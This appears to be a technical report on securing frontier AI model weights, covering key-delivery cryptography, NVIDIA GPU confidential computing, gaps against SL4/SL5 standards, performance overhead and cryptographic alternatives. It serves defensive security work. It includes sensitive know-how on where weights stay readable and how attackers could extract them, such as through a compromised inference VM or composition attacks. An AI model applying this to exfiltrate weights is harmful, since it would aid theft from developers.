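AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten in the version with 128-bit keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview helped find a new attack on a version with fewer rounds. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026), the attack covers seven of the ten rounds and is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous one. It still requires the key's owner to encrypt an impractical number of messages chosen by the attacker. Someone who has only stolen a file of encrypted weights can't choose any messages, so the attack hardly helps them.

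A large quantum computer would not help them much either. The best known general method would reduce the search for a 256-bit key from about 2^256 steps to about 2^128, which is still far too many to carry out.

Misuse of the cipher is a more realistic worry. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are large enough to exceed the amount of data a single key can safely encrypt. AES-GCM, for example, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes as one message. The 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 would need at least 23 messages, each with its own starting value, because repeating one under the same key can reveal information about the contents.

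#### The recorded key

Stolen ciphertext is most vulnerable where the system relies on public-key cryptography. In step 7, the KMS sends the data key through the host, encrypted with the one-time public key. An attacker could record that reply and copy the encrypted weights. If the one-time key uses RSA or elliptic curves, the two common older methods, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could later work out the private key from the public one. The attacker could then decrypt the reply to get the data key and use it to decrypt the weights, without having to break AES. Destroying the old keys in the KMS would not help, because the recorded reply contains the data key.

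The reply also travels inside an encrypted connection between the TEE and the KMS, so the attacker has to break that layer too. A developer can therefore make the recording useless with a software update that uses a quantum-resistant method for either layer. The update protects only later deliveries. If an attacker may have recorded earlier ones, the developer should also change the data key, although that cannot protect a copy of the weights that the attacker already has.

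The leading quantum-resistant standards are ML-KEM for delivering keys and ML-DSA for signatures. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by an internal Claude model, on the kind of mathematics behind both. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a newly formed panel of cryptographers, concludes that the attack is nowhere near practical. The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards, and older attacks need less computation. The panel expects the attack to improve, though, and encourages hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics. It advises against delaying the switch to the new standards, because far smaller quantum computers would break existing public-key systems. On December 3, NIST (2026) said that it "remains confident"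 in its standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their adoption.

A separate discovery may matter more for weights that someone has already stolen. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that an unpublished finding affects algorithms "currently in use". Whitehouse called the finding new and valid, but would not name the algorithms or say whether exploiting it takes a quantum computer. The official advice in response is to adopt quantum-resistant standards faster. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) explains that those standards replace methods for signatures and for establishing keys. This suggests that the finding concerns public-key cryptography and not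 AES, though no agency has confirmed it.

Whitehouse also said that the finding posed no immediate threat and would remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals. This is less reassuring for an AI developer than for a bank's customers, because SL4 and SL5 are meant to protect against states.

Official deadlines roughly show how long governments will trust the older methods. NIST's October 2026 report deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every key size after 2030 (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). The agency now plans a faster schedule but has not announced dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. A developer who wants a model's weights to stay secret into the 2030s should not rely on the older methods to protect key deliveries today.

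#### Signatures that hardware cannot change

In one respect, replacing signatures is less urgent than replacing the encryption on key deliveries. A forged attestation is useless once the KMS stops accepting that type of signature, so a developer is safe if it switches before anyone can forge the old type. But switching does not protect key deliveries that an attacker has already recorded and may be able to decrypt later.

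But signatures may be harder to replace, because the attestation key belongs to the chip and the signing method may be fixed in the hardware. The NSA, quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), warned that such methods "may be difficult to update throughout a device’s operational lifetime" and that owners could face costly hardware replacement. The warning was for operators of national security systems, but an AI data centre has the same problem on a larger scale. If its chips can sign only with elliptic curves, a developer that stops trusting those signatures has to replace the chips or do without attestation.

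## What do today's AI chips protect, and where are the weights still readable?

After the key service releases the key, a program in a confidential virtual machine decrypts the weights in main memory. The model runs on a separate chip, the accelerator, so the weights must then cross a link that the host controls and stay on the accelerator for as long as the service runs. NVIDIA's GPUs have a confidential mode that keeps the host's software from reading the weights on the link or in the GPU, but the weights are still readable inside the virtual machine and in the GPU's own memory.

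### How NVIDIA's confidential mode works

The mode first appeared on NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, and continues on the newer Blackwell generation. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes it as extending a TEE on the CPU, which must support Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The host assigns one or more whole GPUs to a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's driver, the software that controls the GPU, runs inside that machine.

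When the GPU starts, it loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver and the GPU then use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to derive a shared key that the host cannot work out, even though it relays their messages. The GPU also produces an attestation of its firmware and settings, which relies on a key fixed in the chip at the factory. Software in the virtual machine compares this attestation with NVIDIA's reference values, and the GPU runs programs only after this check succeeds. A careful key service therefore requires attestations from both the processor and the GPU before it releases the key for the weights.

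The GPU can read only the memory pages that the virtual machine has marked as shared, and the host can read those too. The driver therefore encrypts each block of weights and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer in shared memory. The GPU copies the ciphertext over PCIe, the link between processor and GPU, then checks it and decrypts it into a protected part of its own memory. The driver and the GPU both count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so the check fails if the host resends an old block.

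NVIDIA publishes little about how its chips' protection works, and much of the software is closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the design on an H100 server by modifying the open parts of the driver and intercepting calls to the closed parts. They found that the driver and GPU derive 44 keys from their shared secret, 32 of them for the engines that copy data in and out. The GPU's computing units cannot write outside the protected memory. Only the copying engines can move data out, and they encrypt it first.

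Gu and colleagues also tested the barrier from the host's side. On an ordinary GPU, an administrator can read the chip's memory and control settings through windows in the processor's address space. The team read the entire 16-megabyte control-settings window, 4 bytes at a time. Of about 4.2 million reads, 7.94% returned a value other than zero or an error in ordinary mode, compared with 0.02% (1,042 reads) in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not documented what those remaining settings do, so nobody outside the company can confirm that they are harmless.

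The driver also sends commands to the GPU's management processor through shared memory. It encrypts their contents, but Gu and colleagues found most of the surrounding information, such as sequence numbers and queue positions, in plaintext. A hostile host could track the commands and perhaps repeat, reorder or drop some of them. This does not reveal the weights, but it gives the host more influence over the GPU than it should have.

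The path the weights take was harder to check. They travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, and the relevant parts of CUDA are closed. Gu and colleagues could see CUDA fetching the right keys but had to infer the rest, and they rated the security of this path "unknown". *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* provides some of the missing evidence. While a B200, a Blackwell GPU, sent 8.25 gibibytes back to the virtual machine, the encryption library there decrypted 8.44 gibibytes in 17,505 calls, as expected if CUDA encrypts everything it copies in bulk. However, the test covered data leaving the GPU, and weights mostly go the other way.

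### Is the GPU's own memory encrypted?

Published descriptions disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in GPU memory. The Blackwell benchmark paper lists GPU memory among the places where they stay encrypted, but Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext there for the GPU to process them.

Nertney and Mandakolathur never say directly whether GPU memory is encrypted. They mention keys used to encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which suggests that it is. But they also describe the GPU decrypting each block of data as it enters protected memory and then processing it. Their list of physical connections that an attacker might tap includes PCIe and the CPU's main memory, but not GPU memory.

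The H100 blocks the host from accessing its memory but does not encrypt that memory. The memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, where common probing tools cannot reach the wires between them, and NVIDIA relied on that instead of encryption. The same is very likely true of the B200, since Nertney and Mandakolathur describe both generations together and do not list memory encryption among Blackwell's additions.

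The difference matters only if the attacker has physical access to the hardware. An administrator who tries to read the GPU's memory from the host fails either way. A laboratory that opened the package of a running chip and tapped the connections to its memory could read the weights if they were in plaintext. Gu and colleagues consider such an attack difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A state agency with access to several servers holding the same model could destroy a few chips and keep trying on the rest.

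### What Blackwell and Rubin added

On Hopper, the basic confidential mode covers one GPU. The H100s that Gu and colleagues used have 80 gigabytes of memory each, far too little for a frontier model. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe mode, in which one virtual machine controls all eight GPUs of a server. This mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but not traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted to preserve performance.

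Blackwell encrypts NVLink too, but software support came after the hardware. The August release notes from NVIDIA (2025) list the B200's confidential mode for one GPU at a time. The June 2026 benchmark paper reports tests on eight B200s with encrypted NVLink.

Blackwell also adds a way to avoid staging buffers. Two industry standards, TDISP and IDE, let a confidential virtual machine admit a device into its TEE and let the hardware encrypt everything on the PCIe link. The GPU could then read the virtual machine's private memory directly. This would mainly improve speed, but it would also remove a source of mistakes, because programmers currently have to decide whether to encrypt each kind of message. The processor, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support the standards. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used staging buffers on both generations,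 and that Linux received its first code for PCIe link encryption in February 2026. The tests on B200s that June used a newer driver and still used staging buffers.

Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. In its largest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, a single protected domain covers 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus. NVIDIA says the chips are in full production. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so one rack has about 20.7 terabytes, enough for thirteen copies of Kimi K3 at 1.56 terabytes each.

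Rubin also brings confidential computing to NVIDIA's own processor. Blackwell GPUs come in eight-GPU servers with Intel or AMD processors, and in 72-GPU racks with NVIDIA's Grace processor. In a comparison table, NVIDIA marks confidential computing as unavailable on Grace and supported on its successor, Vera. NVIDIA's mode depends on a confidential virtual machine, so if the table is right, a Grace-based rack should not be able to use it, even though its GPUs support it. NVIDIA says Blackwell racks underpin many of today's largest AI deployments, so a developer with thousands of these GPUs may be unable to turn the protection on.

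*Secure AI*, from the server maker Supermicro, contradicts this by advertising confidential computing on the GB300 NVL72, a rack that uses Grace. NVIDIA's table is better evidence because NVIDIA designed the processor, but a developer with such racks would want to get a working attestation from one of them before relying on either document.

### Where the weights are readable

The table follows the weights through a server that uses the confidential mode on all its GPUs.

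| Place | Hopper | Blackwell | Who could still read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| File on disk | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | Someone who also gets the key |
| Main memory of the confidential virtual machine | Ciphertext to the host, plaintext to software in the virtual machine | Same | Someone who takes over the virtual machine or breaks the processor's TEE |
| Staging buffers and PCIe link | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | Someone who gets the session keys from the virtual machine |
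| GPU memory | Plaintext, closed to the host | Very likely the same | Someone who controls the virtual machine, or opens the chip's package |
| NVLink between GPUs | Plaintext | Ciphertext | On Hopper, someone who taps the link |
| Network between servers | Depends on the developer's software | Same | Someone who taps the network, if the software doesn't encrypt |

On Hopper, NVLink usually exposes less than the NVLink row suggests, because during inference each GPU normally keeps its own share of the weights and sends the others only intermediate results. Someone recording the link would see weights only when the software moves them between GPUs, for example if one GPU loads a weight file and sends parts of it to the others.

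The network row matters more as models grow. Eight B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, slightly less than Kimi K3 needs for its weights alone. Eight of the newer B300s have about 2.3 terabytes, which is enough. A developer with B200s would have to split the model between two servers, and NVIDIA's eight-GPU mode covers only one server. Usually, software in each virtual machine encrypts whatever it sends over the network. The GPUs do not do this, so the protection depends on that software and its settings.

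### What NVIDIA says the mode does not protect against

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that people with privileged access to the host, hypervisor, storage or network should not be able to see the weights or their keys by normal means. It says the design does not cover a malicious software image, flaws in the inference code, an attacker who takes over the key service's administrator, side channels (clues such as timing or power use) or physical attack.

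The first three exclusions apply to any TEE, and NVIDIA leaves those risks to the developer, but it does partly address side channels. The GPU's performance counters, which programmers use to find slow code, could reveal what a program is doing, so the confidential mode turns them off. The mode also disables the debugging port and limits what the server's management controller can see of the GPU. Engineers who need the counters can use a separate development mode, which a key service should refuse just as it should refuse debug mode on a processor's TEE.

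NVIDIA's documents are not quite consistent about physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur distinguish "basic" attacks, such as fitting a recording device to the PCIe link, from "sophisticated" ones, and exclude only the sophisticated ones. *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attack as excluded without making this distinction. Neither version meets RAND's first condition for SL4.

### Accelerators with and without their own protection

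A developer can use an accelerator in a confidential system in two ways. An accelerator with native support can block the host from accessing its memory, encrypt the data that leaves it and attest to its firmware. If an accelerator lacks these features, the developer can attach it to a TEE on the CPU. Software in the TEE then decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator in plaintext.

An attached accelerator leaves the weights exposed where they are held nearly all the time. They cross PCIe unencrypted, and anyone with administrator rights on the host may be able to read the accelerator's memory through the same kind of window that Gu and colleagues scanned. The developer also has no proof that the accelerator is genuine or that its firmware is unmodified. The arrangement still helps against someone who steals the file or takes over an inference server outside the TEE, but not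 against a hostile hypervisor. The design Anthropic sketched in 2025 had this weakness.

NVIDIA's GPUs support confidential computing natively, but they still depend on the CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE). For example, an attacker who exploits a flaw in vLLM to run code inside the confidential virtual machine can get the weights without breaking the GPU's protection. They can ask the driver to copy the weights back, and the GPU will encrypt them with a key that the virtual machine holds, so the attacker can decrypt them. The GPU cannot distinguish this request from a legitimate one.

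A flaw in the processor's TEE leads to the same result. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies of weaknesses in AMD's SEV and four of weaknesses in Intel's TDX, and conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. The developer therefore has to trust the makers of both the processor and the GPU, since a failure by either can be enough to expose the weights.

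Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that processes users' data without letting Google's staff see it. The service uses AMD's TEE on ordinary processors. On TPUs, the accelerators that run Google's Gemini models, it uses what Google calls a "hardened TPU platform", with security properties "comparable to a typical TEE". TPUs have supported this since Trillium, the sixth generation.

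The hardened machines run only software that passes attestation, which starts from Titan, Google's security chip. Administrators cannot open a command line on them, even in an emergency. The machines check each other's attestation before they connect, and they encrypt the connection. Google's document is about users' data, but keeping administrators off the command line also makes it harder to copy the weights from these machines.

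Google's attestation covers everything from the first changeable code up to the operating system. This suggests that Google trusts the operating system on a TPU machine, whereas a TEE is meant to protect data without trusting it. If so, an intruder who exploited an unknown flaw in the running operating system might reach the weights without changing any fingerprint. RAND bases its argument for trusted hardware on this kind of attacker.

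Outsiders also have less to check. Google compares each machine's attestation with its own internal reference values, and at launch outside experts could not inspect the attestations. Google had hired an auditor to review the design, published fingerprints of its programs and promised to open the attestations to inspection later. This is a smaller problem for Gemini, since Google owns the model, the chips and the data centres. Another developer renting TPUs would need a way to verify them independently of Google.

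### What the SL5 standard asks of the chip

Thiergart and colleagues set requirements for the accelerators in a Weight Enclave, an isolated network inside one building that holds every system with direct access to the weights. They assume the host is already hostile and an attacker may have physical possession of the hardware. The table compares their main requirements with what Blackwell offers.

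| Feature | What the standard requires | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and keys | An identity fixed in the chip at manufacture, and a key store that the host cannot read | Largely present |
| Memory isolation | The accelerator decides what the host may read, and the host cannot override it | Depends on a TEE on the processor |
| Links between chips | Encryption of all data sent from one accelerator to another | Present on NVLink |
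| Tamper protection | Detection of physical attacks wherever data is in plaintext, possibly followed by erasure | Sophisticated physical attacks excluded |
| Signed code | The accelerator checks a signature on every program it runs, not only on firmware | Firmware only; the rest depends on a TEE on the processor |
| Safe combinations | No sequence of approved operations can leak the weights | No mechanism |

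Thiergart and colleagues identify gaps in memory isolation, physical protection and code checking. They add that current accelerators have nothing to prevent composition attacks, in which an attacker chains permitted operations to extract protected data.

The H100 tests show that the GPU enforces its own memory barrier, and the host cannot read protected memory by changing a setting while the GPU runs. But the virtual machine holds the session keys, sends the GPU its programs and can request any data back. The isolation therefore works against the host only as long as the host cannot get into the virtual machine.

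The requirement for signed code would close part of this gap. NVIDIA's GPU checks who signed its firmware but accepts any program the virtual machine sends. Under the standard, the accelerator would reject programs that the developer had not signed. The attacker in the vLLM example could then no longer load a program that packs up the weights. A request to copy memory back might still work unless the accelerator also restricted that.

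Tamper protection is probably the hardest item to add. Banks' security modules erase their keys when someone opens the case, but they are small devices that do little computing. An AI accelerator holds plaintext in its computing units and in the memory stacks beside them. The standard calls for protection in all of these places but leaves the choice of mechanism to each organisation. It also requires anti-tamper measures during design and manufacture, because someone who alters the chip in the factory can bypass all the other protections.

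### Ascend-CC and the removal of the processor

Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, an architecture for AI accelerators that meets several of these demands. Dhar and colleagues proposed it in a 2024 research paper. It does not require trusting the ordinary processor. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks the order of the tasks it runs.

The standard sets out how an accelerator of this kind should handle data. The data arrives encrypted from its origin, so the host only passes on ciphertext. The accelerator removes the host's access to the memory it is about to use, and only then decrypts the data. When it finishes the work, it encrypts the result before restoring the host's access. If it did these steps in the wrong order, the host could briefly read plaintext.

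The host still decides when each task runs, so the order of tasks matters. Suppose the approved operations include one that copies a block of numbers and another that encrypts a result for the user. Both are harmless in their intended places, but a hostile host could try to copy a block of weights and then send it out as if it were an answer. Firmware that accepts only the sequence the developer approved would reject tasks in that order.

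In such a system, the accelerator, rather than the confidential virtual machine, would create the one-time key pair, present its own attestation to the key service and decrypt the weights. Linux, the Python interpreter and most of vLLM could then stay outside the trusted part. This would make RAND's demand for audited code much easier to meet, and a broken processor TEE would no longer expose the weights. However, the developer would depend more on the accelerator's firmware, which chip makers rarely let outsiders examine.

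A developer cannot add these features to chips it has already bought. Researchers had the same problem with Graviton, a 2018 design that required changes to a GPU's command processor. According to Gu and colleagues, the researchers could test it only by emulation because NVIDIA's hardware was closed. Thiergart and colleagues suggest an alternative that doesn't need the chip maker's help. The developer would merge many small operations into a few large programs ("fused kernels") and verify that none of them can leak the weights, alone or combined. The host would then have fewer programs to rearrange, but the developer would have to write and check more complicated software.

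Neither approach has yet proved practical for everything a developer does with a model. Thiergart and colleagues list as open questions whether such checks can work for training, inference, fine-tuning and research into a model's internals, and whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and advise them to press chip makers for new security features now, because the features take years to develop and the designs can still change.

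## What does protection during use cost, and are there alternatives?

On Blackwell GPUs, the confidential mode slows a well-configured inference service by about 1.5 to 3%, and a badly configured one by 30 to 40%. These figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai. No published alternative both hides the weights from a hostile host and runs a large model at a usable speed.

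### What the Blackwell tests found

Asad and Grunseid ran each workload twice on one server, with the same eight B200 GPUs, disks and model files. One run used a confidential virtual machine with the GPUs' confidential mode on, and the other used an ordinary virtual machine with the mode off. Their company has an interest in showing that the protection adds little overhead. They measured only that overhead and did not test whether the protection keeps anyone out.

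| Workload | Cost of the confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) on four GPUs | 1.5% less output |
| The same model on eight GPUs | 2.8 to 3.6% less output |
| Serving Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU, modified software | About 1% less output, 6.5% at worst |
| Serving Qwen3-8B on one GPU, unmodified software | 34 to 39% less output |
| Training a 41-billion-weight model on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | Each step takes 13% longer |
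| Training a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion weights on eight GPUs | Each step takes 11% longer |
| Training the 41-billion-weight model with 8-bit numbers | Each step takes 24% longer |

Asad and Grunseid's headline range for training, 10 to 13%, leaves out the 8-bit run. They recommend 16-bit numbers for confidential training.

A developer with 1,000 servers needs about 31 more to do the same work if a good configuration reduces their output by 3%, and about 540 more if a bad one reduces it by 35%.

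### Where the time goes

The GPU does arithmetic at its usual speed because it works on plaintext. The delays occur when the CPU sends it commands or data, and when GPUs exchange data with each other.

To produce a token, the processor sends the GPU a long series of commands, each of which starts one operation. Sending a command normally takes 3.45 microseconds. In confidential mode, the command crosses an encrypted channel and takes 15.7 microseconds, about 12 more. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per command on a server whose eight GPUs all belong to one confidential system, so they treat 12 microseconds as the minimum increase.

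They tested the effect with a small program that imitates producing one token for each of eight requests, which takes about 181 commands. They then recorded all the commands as a "CUDA graph", a list that the GPU can replay after a single command.

| How the program sends the commands | Mode off | Mode on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2,644 microseconds | 6,358 microseconds | 2.41 |
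| As one graph | 2,500 microseconds | 2,589 microseconds | 1.04 |

The graph removes nearly all of the delay. The 12-microsecond rule accounts for only part of that delay, because 181 commands at 12 microseconds each come to about 2,200 microseconds, while the measured difference is about 3,700.

The rule fits better for vLLM, which splits each step at every attention layer (the part of a model that relates tokens to one another) instead of recording the whole step as one graph, and so still sends about 185 commands. With a model of 9 billion weights and eight requests at a time, output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. Each step took an extra 2.28 milliseconds, close to the 2.22 milliseconds expected from 185 commands at 12 microseconds each. A busier service loses a smaller share of its output, because each step takes longer while the extra time stays the same. Asad and Grunseid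 project a penalty of about 15% at the batch sizes that commercial services use.

The losses of 34 to 39% have a related cause. An inference program normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts work on the next one. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid saw this with SGLang, an inference program similar to vLLM, where output fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens a second with 64 simultaneous requests. When they moved the copying to a separate thread, the time per token dropped from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about what it was without protection. The standard releases they tested lacked this change, so a developer has to check for it or add it.

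When a model is split over several GPUs, encryption adds overhead to every byte that crosses NVLink. It slowed direct copies between B200s by 11 to 18%, and a small write took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. The GPUs exchange the most data while reading a prompt, because they process all of its tokens together, and only a little for each new token after that. Longer answers therefore spread the overhead of reading the prompt over more output. On eight GPUs, the performance loss was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 3% for answers of 2,048.

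A developer can reduce this traffic by using fewer GPUs for each copy of the model. MiniMax-M2.7 produced 94% as much output on four GPUs as on eight, with about half the percentage loss. But MiniMax-M2.7 is small by frontier standards. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 115 gigabytes and would fit on a single B200. Kimi K3 does not fit on eight B200s, so its developer could not reduce traffic this way.

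The loss of output also depends on how the developer divides the model among GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, several GPUs share each layer's calculations and must combine their results before going on. With prompts of about 32,000 tokens, protection reduced output by 14.5% for a model whose attention layers used tensor parallelism, and by 1.9% for another model that kept each request's attention calculations on one GPU. The two models and the number of GPUs differed, so the comparison is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

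Loading the weights is much slower in confidential mode, but it happens only when the service starts. If a developer loads a 1-terabyte model onto eight GPUs at once, each receives 125 gigabytes, which takes 12.5 seconds at about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU. Encryption limits the speed because it runs on only one processor core per GPU. Elsewhere in the same study, Asad and Grunseid give a speed of 3.5 gigabytes per second, without explaining why it differs from the first figure. At that speed, loading would take about 36 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds at the unprotected speed of 51.6 gigabytes per second. Either delay is minor for a service that then runs for days, but a program that keeps moving weights between main memory and the GPU would be delayed at every transfer.

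### What operators give up

In confidential mode, engineers lose the GPU's performance counters. NVIDIA's profiler still runs, but it no longer records what happens on the GPU. The GPU's fine-grained timers become unreliable and can return negative durations. NVIDIA restricts the profiler and timers to limit side channels.

Losing timers can slow the service itself, because inference software often tries several versions of an operation, times each one and keeps the fastest. With faulty timings, it may keep a slow one. Asad and Grunseid avoided this by switching to another clock on the GPU. Engineers can still measure total output and monitor the work done on the CPU.

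Confidential mode also disables some fast ways of moving data. The switch that connects the GPUs can no longer send one GPU's data to all the others at once, so software that relies on this has to use a slower method. Programs also cannot reserve "pinned" main memory, which normally speeds up copies to the GPU.

Power use does not rise. A GPU that waits more often draws less power, though it also does less work. The mode reserves about 700 megabytes of each B200's memory, out of more than 180 gigabytes.

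### Other measurements, and the missing one

In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured similar performance losses on older hardware. They work at ETH Zurich and have no stated tie to Confidential.ai, though Intel supported the research and supplied equipment. On a rented H100, confidential mode reduced the throughput of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights by 4.4 to 7.5%, and the loss shrank with longer prompts and more simultaneous requests.

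This result is hard to reconcile with the loss of a third that Asad and Grunseid reported with vLLM on a model of similar size. Chrapek and colleagues also used vLLM, but a much older version, on a different GPU and processor. Either the software version or the hardware might explain the gap, but nobody has tested which. A developer would be wise to measure the loss with its own software before assuming it will be 3%.

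Chrapek and colleagues also ran models entirely on Intel processors, without a GPU. Intel's two kinds of TEE reduced throughput by less than 10% and made each token take up to 20% longer, as long as the model ran on one processor chip. When they spread a model over two chips, the overhead of TDX rose to between 12 and 24%, partly because the software placed data in the wrong chip's memory. Part of the TDX overhead comes from using a virtual machine, which reduced performance by 1.8 to 5.4% even without protection. Asad and Grunseid compared one virtual machine with another, so their figures exclude that part.

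Neither study measured how confidential mode affects a model that runs across several GPU servers, which is how a developer would have to run the largest models on B200s. Servers normally use RDMA to send data straight from one GPU's memory to another's over the network. Confidential mode blocks this direct route on the B200, so the data has to pass through the CPUs and their encrypted buffers at both ends. For rented H100 servers, Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, compared with 40 without it. Encrypting the network connection can slow the transfer further.

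The effect depends on how much data the servers exchange. Many large services use one group of GPUs to read prompts and another to write answers, and the first group sends its intermediate results to the second. If those results total 12 gigabytes, the transfer takes 0.3 seconds at 40 gigabytes per second but 4 seconds at 3 gigabytes per second, a delay that a user waiting for an answer would notice. TDISP, the standard that lets a device join a TEE directly, could restore the fast route once both the GPU and the network card support it.

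Asad and Grunseid also left out the time needed for attestation and for starting a confidential virtual machine. The largest model they tested had 397 billion weights, about a seventh as many as Kimi K3.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware with plaintext. A server can add or multiply two encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the result is an encryption of their sum or product.

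Most systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, which encrypts long lists of numbers together. It can add lists, multiply them and shift their contents. Systems must approximate every other operation, such as division, by combining these three. An encrypted list can go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the server must refresh it with a procedure called bootstrapping, which takes a lot of computation.

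Critics of homomorphic encryption often cite its speed. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for confidential inference, gives a figure of about 0.2 tokens per second for a homomorphic system called THOR. The figure seems to come from an experiment in *THOR*, by Moon, Yoo and colleagues, that took 10.43 minutes to process 128 tokens on one GPU. That is about 0.2 tokens per second, but the model used, BERT-base, has only 110 million weights and processes text without generating any.

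Newer software is much faster. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran THOR's calculation in 24.6 seconds on one A100 GPU and in 4.94 seconds on eight H100s. It also processed a prompt of 128 private tokens with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in 21.6 seconds on eight GPUs.

That is still far too slow for a commercial service. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) took 43 seconds for a similar prompt on eight B200s. Without encryption, one GPU needs about 0.02 seconds, so encryption made the work more than 2,000 times slower on eight times the hardware. These times cover only reading the prompt, and a long answer needs hundreds of further steps.

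Even a fast version of these systems would not protect the weights from theft. They encrypt the user's prompt so that the server's operator can't read it, but the server holds the weights in plaintext, where an intruder can copy them as easily as before.

A developer could encrypt the weights instead, which would in principle protect them even from a host with physical access to the chips. This would take more computation. Once the first layer has multiplied the prompt by encrypted weights, its results are encrypted too, so later layers have to multiply ciphertext by ciphertext. That requires an additional step called key switching, which Moon and colleagues found already dominates the running time. Memory would also be a problem. Jayashankar and colleagues calculated that Llama 3 needs 112 terabytes when prepared for this kind of computation. They reduced that by a factor of more than 100,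 but their compression method was designed for plaintext weights.

The answers would also come out encrypted. Decrypting each one would require a key that also decrypts the weights, so the developer would still need a well-protected machine to hold that key.

### Multi-party computation

Multi-party computation splits secret numbers among several computers, so that no single computer can read them. For example, a developer could split a weight of 0.5 into 7.3 and −6.8 and send each part to a different company. Each part looks random on its own. If each company multiplies its part by an input of 2, they get 14.6 and −13.6, which add up to the right answer, 1.

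In a real model, the inputs are also secret, and the companies have to exchange messages whenever they multiply two secret numbers. Functions such as division need many exchanges. Moon and colleagues say the method can't avoid this communication, although it often runs faster than homomorphic encryption. *FESC* (2026), a paper on private inference, cites PUMA, a system advertised as "Secure inference of LLaMA-7B in five minutes". Some other systems require changes to the model. SPRINT, for example, requires the developer to fine-tune the model before serving it, according to *OpenPcc*.

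If a developer splits the weights among separate companies, an intruder who takes over one company's servers gets only random-looking numbers. The method fails if the companies collude or if one attacker breaks into all of them. A criminal group might find that hard, but a state with enough staff for several operations at once might not. The developer could not use two of its own data centres instead, because the same administrators might control both.

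Many published systems would not protect the weights even from one intruder, because the service provider keeps the whole model while splitting the work with the user. Like most homomorphic systems, they are designed to hide the user's prompt.

### Keeping part of the model in a TEE

Before GPUs had a confidential mode, researchers tried to combine a slow TEE on the CPU with a fast, untrusted GPU. In Slalom, a 2019 design by Tramèr and Boneh, the TEE gives the GPU the large multiplications but disguises the inputs. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the secret input is 2. The TEE adds a random number, say 9, and sends 11. The GPU returns 5.5. The TEE has already computed 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, so it subtracts that to get the answer, 1.

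The input stays hidden from the GPU, but the weights are exposed because the GPU needs them in plaintext. The same is true of the newer design in *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026), which ran nearly twice as fast as a TEE on the processor alone.

Other designs disguise the weights. SOTER multiplies them by a secret random number before giving them to the GPU, and the TEE reverses the effect afterwards. If the secret number were 8, the GPU would receive a weight of 0.5 as 4. For some of its operations, TwinShield combines multiplication by secret numbers with a secret reordering, but Batan Arachchige and colleagues point out that its designers offer no proof that this combination is secure.

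Simple disguises preserve too much of the original pattern. Multiplying every weight in a block by eight, for instance, leaves the ratios between them unchanged. *MirageNet* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this when the secret model resembles a public one, as it does if its developer further trained a public model. The attacker looks for disguised blocks that point in nearly the same direction as blocks of the public model, then works out the simple transformation that connects them. If the developer disguised only some of the weights, the disguised blocks may stand out because their values follow an unusual distribution.

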